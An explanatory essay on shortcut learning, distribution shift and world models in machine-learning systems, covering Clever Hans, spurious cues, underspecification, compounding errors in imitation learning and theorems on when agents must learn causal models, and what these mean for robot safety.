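# Brittle Heuristics and World Models in AI Systems, and What They Mean for Robot Safety

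## Rules of thumb, world models and machines that act

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules an engineer writes, so it is hard to know what a system has learned. A program that correctly labels photographs of horses may have learned what a horse looks like, or it may have learned to detect something else that tends to appear in those photographs. Nobody will notice the difference until the photographs change. Researchers disagree about how far current AI systems, including those that drive cars and move robot arms, depend on such rules of thumb and how far they contain a coherent internal model of the world they operate in. The answer matters for safety because a machine that moves can hurt someone the first time its rule of thumb fails.

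### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is Hans, a horse that a teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling and the calendar by tapping a hoof. On September 12, thirteen people, including a circus manager, the director of the zoological garden and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a statement that they had found no tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signals of any kind then familiar.

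Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran the tests that overturned this. In *Clever Hans*, he describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans tapped the numbers on cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew them and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, against 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Large blinders had the same effect, with Hans answering correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

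The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up almost imperceptibly when the count reached the answer. Hans started tapping when they bent forward and stopped when their heads came up. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times.

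Hans was giving right answers on the wrong basis, and no number of further correct answers under the old conditions would have shown this. A test that broke the link between the questioner's posture and the solution did. The September commission had come close to finding the problem. It ran five trials in which von Osten did not know the number he was asking about, and Hans nearly always failed to do the sum. In its record, the commission suggested that a muddled instruction was the reason.

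### The vocabulary

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that gives the right answer in many cases without representing why it is right, such as picking the busiest restaurant in an unfamiliar town. A *shortcut* is a heuristic that a system learns from a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows in pasture but misses a cow on a beach, because it learned to rely on grass to identify cows.

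The beach photograph is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A person who learned to drive in a dry country has the same problem when it snows. The snow is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

A *world model* is an internal representation of an environment's states and how they change, including in response to actions. Most people have a world model of their own kitchen, which lets them find the light switch in the dark and predict that a pan of milk left on a hot stove will boil over.

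The idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking has three steps. A person translates some outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. An engineer can find out this way whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. The model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers, but it reproduced the rise and fall of the water by combining oscillations of different frequencies. Craik conjectured that the brain works in a similar way. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and react to situations before they arose. He also pointed out that any working model must break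 down somewhere, since it differs from what it imitates. It is therefore more informative to ask what a system models, and for which purposes the model is good enough, than to ask only whether the system has a world model.

Current researchers use the term more loosely than Craik's picture suggests. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that a network's internal state contain a simplified state of the world which some simple function can read out. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan. They deliberately leave the effects of actions aside. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, passes on a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT that helps here, with the solar system as the example:

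- A lookup table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions.
- A map also shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where they will be.
- A gravitational simulator can in addition answer "what if" questions, such as how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

A system may rank high on this scale for one part of its world and low for another, in which case its model is partial.

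A representation is *grounded* when perception or action ties it to the things and events it stands for. A child who has touched a hot stove has a grounded idea of "hot". *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a system without such grounding, which correctly explains how to pick up a glass but cannot estimate the glass's mass or detect that it is starting to slip. The monograph cautions against concluding that systems trained on text and images have no physical knowledge. It treats as unresolved whether the regularities they have learned support reliable action when objects and surroundings change.

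*Embodied AI* is AI that senses and acts on the physical world in a continuous loop, as a robot vacuum cleaner or a driverless car does. Its *policy* is the learned function that turns its observations and its goal or instruction into an action, much as a practised driver eases off when brake lights come on ahead. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes such policies as mapping observations directly to actions. This mapping does not require the policy to predict the effects of its actions, and whether a VLA learns to do so anyway is an empirical question.

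### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that deployed AI systems are collections of heuristics and have no coherent model of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* comes near to this for generative AI, which it describes as learning "bags of heuristics", meaning many disconnected rules for specific scenarios, some of which may contradict each other. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues that language models are built to work without the explicit world models that classical software relies on, such as a video game's record of the map, the characters and what the player is carrying. This supports the strong form only indirectly, because a network can learn something that serves the same purpose without having a data structure that a programmer could point to.

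The weak form holds that deployed systems have partial models that work in ordinary conditions, and that they fall back on heuristics in rare ones. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell thinks that people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics too. She was more sceptical about language models. In early 2025 she found them much less brittle than older networks, but still saw no strong evidence that they had abstract world models.

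If a street is blocked, a route planner with a street map can remove that street and search for another way. If the strong form is true, the planner has no map, only a large number of rules about which turn to take where, and a small closure should cause disproportionately many errors. In the best-known result of this kind, blocking 1% of Manhattan's streets badly degraded a language model's taxi directions. If the weak form is true, the planner should handle ordinary roadworks but fail at something unusual, like a fire hose lying across an unmarked road.

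Suppose a robot arm always saw a mug to the left of a plate during training, and someone then moves the mug. On the strong form, we should expect the arm to keep reaching to the left of the plate, perhaps even when the mug has been taken away. On the weak form, we should expect it to follow the mug around the table but fail when, for instance, the mug is on its side and half hidden by a cloth.

A single failure is compatible with either form, so telling them apart requires a pattern of failures. If the strong form is right, performance should drop as soon as the cue is removed, even when the new situation would seem ordinary to a person. If the weak form is right, failures should become more common as situations become rarer. Both forms can also be made too easy to defend. Nothing could refute the weak form if its defenders credit every success to the partial model and blame every failure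 on the fallback, so they need to state in advance which conditions count as rare for the system in question. Defenders of the strong form can explain any success by positing more heuristics, since enough of them will cover any finite list of tests.

### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually test a learned system on a randomly chosen portion of their data that they held back from training. Because the held-back data come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same accidental cues. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules work on these images and on held-back images of the same kind: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels,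 since the moons are smaller. The network had learned location, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on a widely used collection of about 10,000 images. Both had excellent test scores, including on horses. They then computed which pixels had contributed most to each decision. For the deep neural network, these pixels showed the horse and rider. For the other classifier, an older type of model, they were mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a previously unnoticed source tag. When the tag was cut out, the older model no longer recognised those pictures as horses, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed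 its output from "car" to "horse". The neural network also relied partly on an artefact when classifying aeroplanes, namely the artificial padding at the edges of the image. A system can evidently use sound evidence for one category and an artefact for another without its test score revealing the difference.

Changing the test helps, as it did with Hans, but passing a changed test does not prove that a system has a world model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data, and it cautions that one of them may do well on the unfamiliar data by accident. Li and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system has a world model. A program could correctly predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and few people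 would say that it had a model of the game. The lack of a model hardly matters in noughts and crosses, where the table can cover every case, but it matters on a city street, where no table can.

### When a rule of thumb is enough

Heuristics can still be useful. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define them as efficient processes that ignore part of the information, and argue that how well they work in an uncertain world must be measured. Sometimes they work extremely well. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, describes how scouts of a small ant species judge whether a crack in a rock is large enough for the colony. A scout wanders inside for a fixed time, laying a scent trail, then leaves, comes back and wanders again, counting how often it crosses its own trail. More crossings mean a smaller floor. The geometry is the same as in Buffon's needle, an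 eighteenth-century problem. A needle of length *l*, dropped on a floor of parallel strips of width *t* (with *l* no greater than *t*), lands across a line with probability 2*l*/(π*t*), so crossings become rarer as the lines get further apart. At a site half the required size, the ants' crossings are 1.96 times as frequent, close to the factor of two that the formula implies.

Catching a ball is the best-known human case. A fielder who watches the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays steady will arrive where it lands without working out its path. *Computational elements of natural vision* reports a mathematical analysis in which the main ball-catching heuristics are optimal, provided that the catcher has time to keep tracking the ball. When time is short compared with the delay in the catcher's senses, the best policy switches to prediction, which is closer to using a model. The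 weak form of the claim describes machines that do roughly the reverse, resorting to rules of thumb in unfamiliar situations where nobody has checked them.

The ant's rule relies on a geometric link between trail crossings and floor area that holds in any crevice, whereas the source tag was linked to horses only in one collection of photographs. For a robot or a car, the practical issue is whether the link a heuristic relies on still holds where the machine will work.

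### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this dispute. Theory can explain why training tends to produce shortcuts and when a system needs a world model to succeed. Experiments on board games and street grids, where researchers know the true rules, can show whether a network's internal state matches the actual state of the game or grid. These experiments use *probes*, simple predictors trained on the network's internal activations to test what information they hold, and *causal interventions*, deliberate changes to an input or activation to see whether the network's behaviour changes. Experiments on models that predict video can test whether a system has learned a physical rule or is matching new scenes to similar old ones.

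Researchers can change a robot's camera image or instruction to find which inputs its policy depends on, and use stress tests to measure how far its success rate falls when the lighting, the objects or their positions change. Some robots are directed by general-purpose models, and question tests measure what these models can work out about space and physics, but a correct answer about a glass does not show that the robot can grip one securely. Crash statistics from driverless fleets measure how often harm occurs on the roads where the cars drive, including in rare situations, but a low crash rate could result from almost any internal mechanism. Investigators can sometimes use reports of individual failures to trace an error to the cue that caused it, but not to estimate how common such errors are.

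## Why training favours shortcuts

Training a network means reducing its errors on a fixed set of examples. Engineers attach the right answer to each example and choose a *loss function*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. An algorithm called *gradient descent* changes the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the outputs, so if relying on an accidental cue leads to slightly fewer errors than relying on the intended one, it also gives a lower loss, whether or not the cue will still work elsewhere.

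### The orange vest

Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to stop for people, using 1,000 scenes that each contain one person. In 980 of them the person wears an orange vest, so the rule "stop for orange" misses 20 people. The rule "stop for a human shape" misses 30, because shelving partly hides them. If training has to settle on one of these rules, it settles on orange because that rule makes fewer errors. The orange rule also does better when the company tests the robot on new scenes from the same warehouse, because vests are just as common in those.

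At the robot's next site, only 40% of people wear vests. The orange rule detects 40% of the people there, while the shape rule still detects 97%. The orange rule's one-point advantage has become a 57-point disadvantage, although nobody mislabelled a scene or ran the test incorrectly.

A network could also learn both cues. The rule "stop for orange or a human shape" misses only people who have no vest and are partly hidden. If shelving hides people with and without vests equally often, the rule would miss people in 3% of the 20 scenes without vests, or less than one person in 1,000, and would catch 98.2% of people at the new site. Training that reduced error far enough would therefore lead to a better rule than either cue alone. But once the network has learned orange, only those 20 scenes still produce large errors, and they give it little push towards learning what people look like.

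### Shortcut opportunities

In their 2020 general account of shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues noted that the most common loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. A classifier only has to separate the categories in its dataset, so it can use any feature that does this, even one that has little or nothing to do with what defines the category.

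The other half of their account is that the data usually contain many such features. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. As with the source tag on the horse pictures, testing on held-back scans from the same hospitals could not reveal this.

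The shortcut a network takes also depends on its design. The small network that sorted stars from moons by their location had separate connections for each part of the image. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have used location in this way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore argue that the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation algorithm together determine what is easy to learn.

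Later work has weakened one of the best-known examples of shortcut learning, the claim that convolutional networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape. Many researchers drew that conclusion after networks labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that such pictures force a choice between conflicting cues. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts rather than the whole outline. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance substantially. They also found that medical imaging models depended more on colour, and remote sensing models more on texture. The general account of shortcut learning still stands, but it is risky to assume that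 a shortcut documented in one field or one generation of networks is also present in another.

### The preference for simple features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which features networks learn most easily, using images made of two halves. One half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other was a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to get every answer right. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Using larger networks or several standard methods for improving robustness did not change this.

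Later work shows that the networks can still learn something about the harder feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same two-part images and reports that the highest-ranked components of trained networks generally do detect the photograph. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related result, in which retraining only a network's final layer on data from the new setting recovered the intended features. So a network may contain the information it needs and still produce its output from the shortcut. Finding information inside a network therefore does not establish that the network uses it, which matters for the dispute about world models.

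There is also a simple condition for when the accidental cue wins. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives it for a linear model in which the intended feature is always right and the cue agrees with the correct label in a share α of the examples. If the cue has strength β<sub>s</sub> and the intended feature β<sub>c</sub>, the model leans on the cue when

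β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples where the cue helps minus the share where it misleads. A cue that is right 98% of the time needs to be only about 4% stronger than the intended feature for training to favour it, while one that is right 70% of the time needs to be two and a half times as strong. Strength here means how large the feature is in the input, so a bright orange vest makes a good shortcut.

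The preference for simplicity comes only partly from gradient descent. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts findings that networks with random weights already favour simple functions before training, because of the mathematical functions their units compute. The optimisation algorithm also affects the outcome. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the standard algorithm with a newer one, Muon, on handwritten digits with an added pixel that correlates with the label. The standard algorithm's preference for simplicity helped when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, that preference hurt, and Muon did better because it learned both features at the same time.

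### Equal scores, different models

In the vest example the shortcut has the best score, so we should expect every training run to produce the same defect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from cases where several rules score equally well. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models with equivalent scores on held-back data. If 970 people had worn vests instead of 980, the orange rule and the shape rule would have tied at 30 errors each, and which one the robot learned could have depended on the network's random starting weights.

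An epidemic provides a simple illustration. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 with a *D* of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a *D* of 10. Both pairs fit the early case counts perfectly, but the model's equations put the peak at about 23% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 40% for the second. Fitting the early data more precisely would not help to choose between them.

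D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the classifiers scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. The team also trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of them gave nearly identical confidence estimates for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different ones for a fifth type not in that data.

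Recent work confirms the effect in other fields. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seed. Their word error rates varied by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-back recordings and by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of speech. The second collection was harder, but this explained only part of the larger spread. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

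*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) recounts the well-known pattern that models that score better on familiar data also tend to score better on unfamiliar data. I think this is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found, because the pattern comes from comparing models whose ordinary scores differ a lot, while they compared models whose scores were practically the same. A developer can reasonably expect a model that scores much higher to be more robust. But a developer who retrains a robot's person detector and gets the same test score as before cannot assume that the new detector will behave like the old one at a new site, and needs to rerun the stress tests on the model that will ship.

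### When outputs change later inputs

So far each input has been independent of what the system did before, but a robot's or car's actions determine what its camera sees next. Suppose a company trains a driving policy by *imitation learning*, which means having it copy recorded human driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show a car drifting onto the verge. If the policy makes a small steering error, it puts the car in a position the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another.

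*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step while in situations like the demonstrated ones. If errors did not affect later inputs, we would expect ε*T* errors in total.

Now assume the worst, namely that after its first mistake the policy is lost and gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs *T* errors, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on down to a single error at the last step. If the chance of a first mistake is at most ε at each step, the expected total is at most

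ε*T* + ε(*T* − 1) + … + ε = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which is roughly half of ε*T*². The other half comes from the fact that ε is only an average over the steps. The mistakes might be concentrated at the start, where they do the most damage. In the extreme case the policy errs at step 1 with probability ε*T* and then loses all *T* steps, for an expected total of ε*T*².

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead into unfamiliar states. In the extreme case, nine runs out of ten are flawless, and in the tenth the policy gets every step wrong. A developer who watched five runs could easily see no errors.

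### When corrections help

The remedy is to collect data in the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a way to do this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy first learns from an expert's demonstrations of the task. It then acts, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy got into. The engineers add these corrections to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat.

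With enough rounds, the policy makes at most about *u*ε*T* extra errors, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself and *u* is the most errors that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This limit grows linearly with *T* if *u* doesn't depend on the length of the task, as when the expert can get back on track within a few steps. If a wrong action adds at most 5 errors, the numbers above give a limit of 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5 extra errors. But ε will be high if the policy can't learn the corrections.

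A misaligned gripper meets the condition because a person can show how to realign it, but a glass that has fallen on the floor does not. In that case, *u* can be as large as the whole remaining task, and the guarantee is again no better than ε*T*².

Developers still use this idea. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes CorrectNav, a navigation system that repeatedly collects its own failed routes and generates corrections to train on. In *Recova* (2026), a robot asks for human help when none of its recovery routines works, and the person's demonstration becomes training data for a separate recovery policy.

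### What newer theory changes

The 2010 bound depends on how often the policy's action matches the expert's. This makes sense for chess moves, but a steering angle almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of smooth, deterministic policies can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems whose experts look alike in the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell which system it is in.

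They also found ways around this problem. One is to collect expert data that are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Others are to use policies with a more complex kind of randomness, such as the diffusion policies now popular in robotics, or to have the policy commit to several actions at once, known as *action chunking*. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) calculates how much chunking helps in the worst case. For a task of *H* steps and chunks of *k* actions, a factor of 2<sup>*H*</sup> falls to roughly (*k* + 1)<sup>*H*/*k*</sup>. With 20 steps and chunks of 4, the factor drops from about a million to about 3,000. Oddly, a policy that acts one step at a time on delayed observations gets the same reduction.

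These are worst cases, and real robots usually do much better. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) finds that compounding errors mattered most with the smallest training set (100 demonstrations) and only partly explain why robots often perform better when they execute several actions before looking again. So I would use the theory to understand how a policy can fail, not to predict how often it will.

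### Does more data solve the problem?

The obvious objection is that all this is a symptom of small datasets. In the vest example, more data of the same kind would not reverse the ranking of the two rules. With 10,000 scenes from the same warehouse, the orange rule makes 200 errors and the shape rule 300. But suppose the company adds just 11 scenes of people without vests to the original 1,000. The orange rule now makes 31 errors and the shape rule slightly over 30, so the shape rule wins. (In practice it would take more than 11, since orange is also the easier feature to learn.)

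Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when developers add data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise answer by treating learning as finding the shortest description of the data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state the rule, plus extra bits for every example that the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple rule gives the shortest description when there are few examples, but the extra bits add up as examples accumulate, until a more accurate rule gives a shorter one, however complicated it is. If the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example (these numbers are also invented), it becomes the better choice after 100,000 examples. More varied data might raise the saving to 0.5 bits, and then 20,000 examples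 would be enough.

In tests on coloured, handwritten digits, networks relied on colour at first when it was an easy but less reliable cue, then switched to the digit's shape as the dataset grew. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Ordinary training on 500 coloured digits reached 69% accuracy on data where the colours had changed, 13 points behind a comparison model given only grey images. With 2,000 digits, it reached 90% and the gap was 3 points.

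More training data can also lead networks to use shortcuts. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks that were harder to learn than the digit but predicted the answer better. Networks used the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when trained on more. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory assumes cleanly separate features, which real scenes rarely have.

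So the objection is partly right. More data helps when the intended feature predicts the answer more accurately than the cue does in the training data. This requires examples where the cue and the answer don't go together. For the warehouse robot, that means people without vests and vests without people, such as one hanging on a hook. Changing the lighting or the shelves would leave the link between vests and people intact. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) similarly finds that new environments and objects help more than further demonstrations with the old ones.

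The company can add those scenes only if someone has noticed the vests. Variety may help even with cues that nobody has identified. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), models trained on more kinds of misleading cues also improved on kinds they had not seen, but they got worse on ordinary images.

A machine that acts also needs examples of the situations its own mistakes produce, and some of those are too dangerous to stage. *Recova* therefore reproduces failures in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings. It still relies on physical trials to check the corrections, because real contact and camera images can differ from simulated ones.

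## When reliable behaviour requires a world model

Even if training tends to produce shortcuts, a machine may not need anything better. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that most intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. A robot can check whether a door is open by looking at it, whereas a stored map takes work to keep current and may be wrong.

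Brooks's laboratory built robots on this principle. One of them, Herbert, was meant to collect empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm moved until the fingers were on either side of a can, and the hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between the fingers, so the arm didn't have to signal the hand that it had found a can. In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks objected only to the kind of model that AI researchers of the time thought a robot must have, an objective one that tracked every object individually. A historical review with the same title quotes him remarking that the paper "is often criticized for advocating absolutely no representation".

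But a robot can only observe the present. A camera can show that the floor ahead is wet, but not whether the robot would skid if it braked there. A robot doesn't need to predict such outcomes if each situation calls for one fixed response, which may be nearly true for collecting cans. This is less likely to be true for a machine that has to cope with changed conditions or pursue many different goals.

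People often cite a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 against Brooks's view. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved much less than that. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem only establishes that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A valve stuck half open also meets this condition, so meeting it doesn't show that a regulator models the system.

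### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. *Regret*, written δ, is the average score of the best possible policy minus the agent's average score. A *causal model* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probability of each effect given its causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it can predict what happens when somebody changes part of the environment. For example, wet pavements and open umbrellas are correlated because rain leads to both, so a causal model can predict that hosing down the pavement won't make people open umbrellas.

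The shifts in the theorem are interventions on features of the environment, such as fixing a variable at one value or moving an object ten centimetres to the left, and random mixtures of these interventions. The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told must know at least as much.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a speed without seeing the floor. Driving fast earns 1 point on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, while driving slowly always earns 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) An observer wants to know the probability *p* that the floor gets wet when somebody turns on the sprinklers, but can only watch the robot's choices.

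The observer tells the robot that with probability *q* someone has turned on the sprinklers, and that otherwise someone has made sure the floor is dry. Driving fast then earns 1 − *qp* on average, where *p* is the probability of a wet floor with the sprinklers on. A robot with no regret drives fast when *qp* is below 0.4 and slows down when it is above. If the robot switches at *q* = 0.5, *p* must be 0.8. A similar test with the sprinklers off gives the probability of a wet floor without them, and if the two probabilities differ, the sprinklers affect the floor. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score, then works backwards through their causes.

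If the robot's regret can be up to 0.05 points, it may switch a little early or late. A switch at *q* = 0.5 then shows only that *p* is between 0.7 and 0.9. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any of these shifts.

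The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem applies only to agents that do well under every mixture of such interventions on all the relevant variables, which is far more than any robot test covers. The proof also covers only decisions, such as classifying an image, that do not change the part of the environment that determines the score, so it excludes most of what a robot does. Richens and Everitt expected that others could lift this restriction, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025 for sequences of decisions.

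### Pursuing many goals

The second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the success of robot policies trained without an explicit model has largely supported Brooks's view. But they prove that such policies must contain a model if they are general enough.

In their setting, taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with some probability *P*. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has depth 3. An agent has failure rate δ (a different δ from the regret above) if it achieves every goal up to depth *n* at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would. From the policy alone, it is then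 possible to compute an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

To extract the estimate, one gives the agent either-or goals and sees which half it pursues. Suppose a gripper carries out a fixed lifting motion and drops the mug with probability *P*. The mug lands on a cushion, so the robot can try again. The robot can achieve its goal in two ways:

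- It presses the left button, then makes ten lifts with at most *k* drops.
- It presses the right button, then makes ten lifts with more than *k* drops.

The first press commits the robot to one of these, so it shows which outcome the policy treats as more likely. As *k* rises, a perfect agent switches from right to left when *k* reaches the median number of drops. If *P* is 0.3, the chance of at most two drops is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so the agent switches at *k* = 3 and the estimate of *P* is 3/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 2 to 4. More lifts give a finer estimate but make the goal deeper, since each lift adds two sub-goals (making the lift and getting the outcome). Ten lifts plus the button press give a depth of 21.

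Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the procedure can work even when the theorem's assumptions are not met, at least in a small artificial world.

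They also proved that the result fails for agents that seek only immediate outcomes. If the goal is to have a door open at the next moment, the agent has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Even if the agent is optimal, one can't infer a useful bound on those probabilities from its choices. Brooks's position therefore holds for behaviour that needs no looking ahead, but not for an agent that must compare long courses of action across a wide range of goals.

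### One-in-a-thousand events

The error bound shrinks as *P* gets smaller, but more slowly than *P* itself. Take an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 10. For an event with *P* = 0.5 the bound is about 0.25, or half of *P*. For an event with *P* = 0.001 it is

√(2 × 0.001 × 0.999/(9 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.016,

which is about 16 times *P*. The agent can meet the theorem's conditions while its policy treats the event as impossible on the goals used in the proof.

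At depth 10, the gripper can make only four lifts. If the chance of a drop on each lift is *P* = 0.001, the chance of no drops in four lifts is 99.6%, so even a perfect agent always bets on few drops. It would make the same choices if drops were impossible or if they happened on one lift in ten.

Setting the bound equal to *P* gives the depth at which the guarantee starts to say something about a rare event:

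*n* − 1 = 2(1 − *P*)/(*P*(1 − δ)).

For *P* = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, *n* is about 2,200 sub-goals, or 1,100 lifts. A perfect agent would still need about 2,000 sub-goals, so the difficulty comes almost entirely from the event's rarity rather than the agent's mistakes. For a one-in-a-million event, *n* is about 2.2 million.

An agent can also ignore a hazard and still have a low failure rate. Suppose the best possible agent would avoid a hazard, while another ignores it and so has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time it is exposed. The second agent still succeeds at least 90% as often as the first on any goal with up to 105 exposures. A developer who only measured success rates on goals of that length could consider it competent, even though it would fail about once a day if it were exposed 1,000 times a day.

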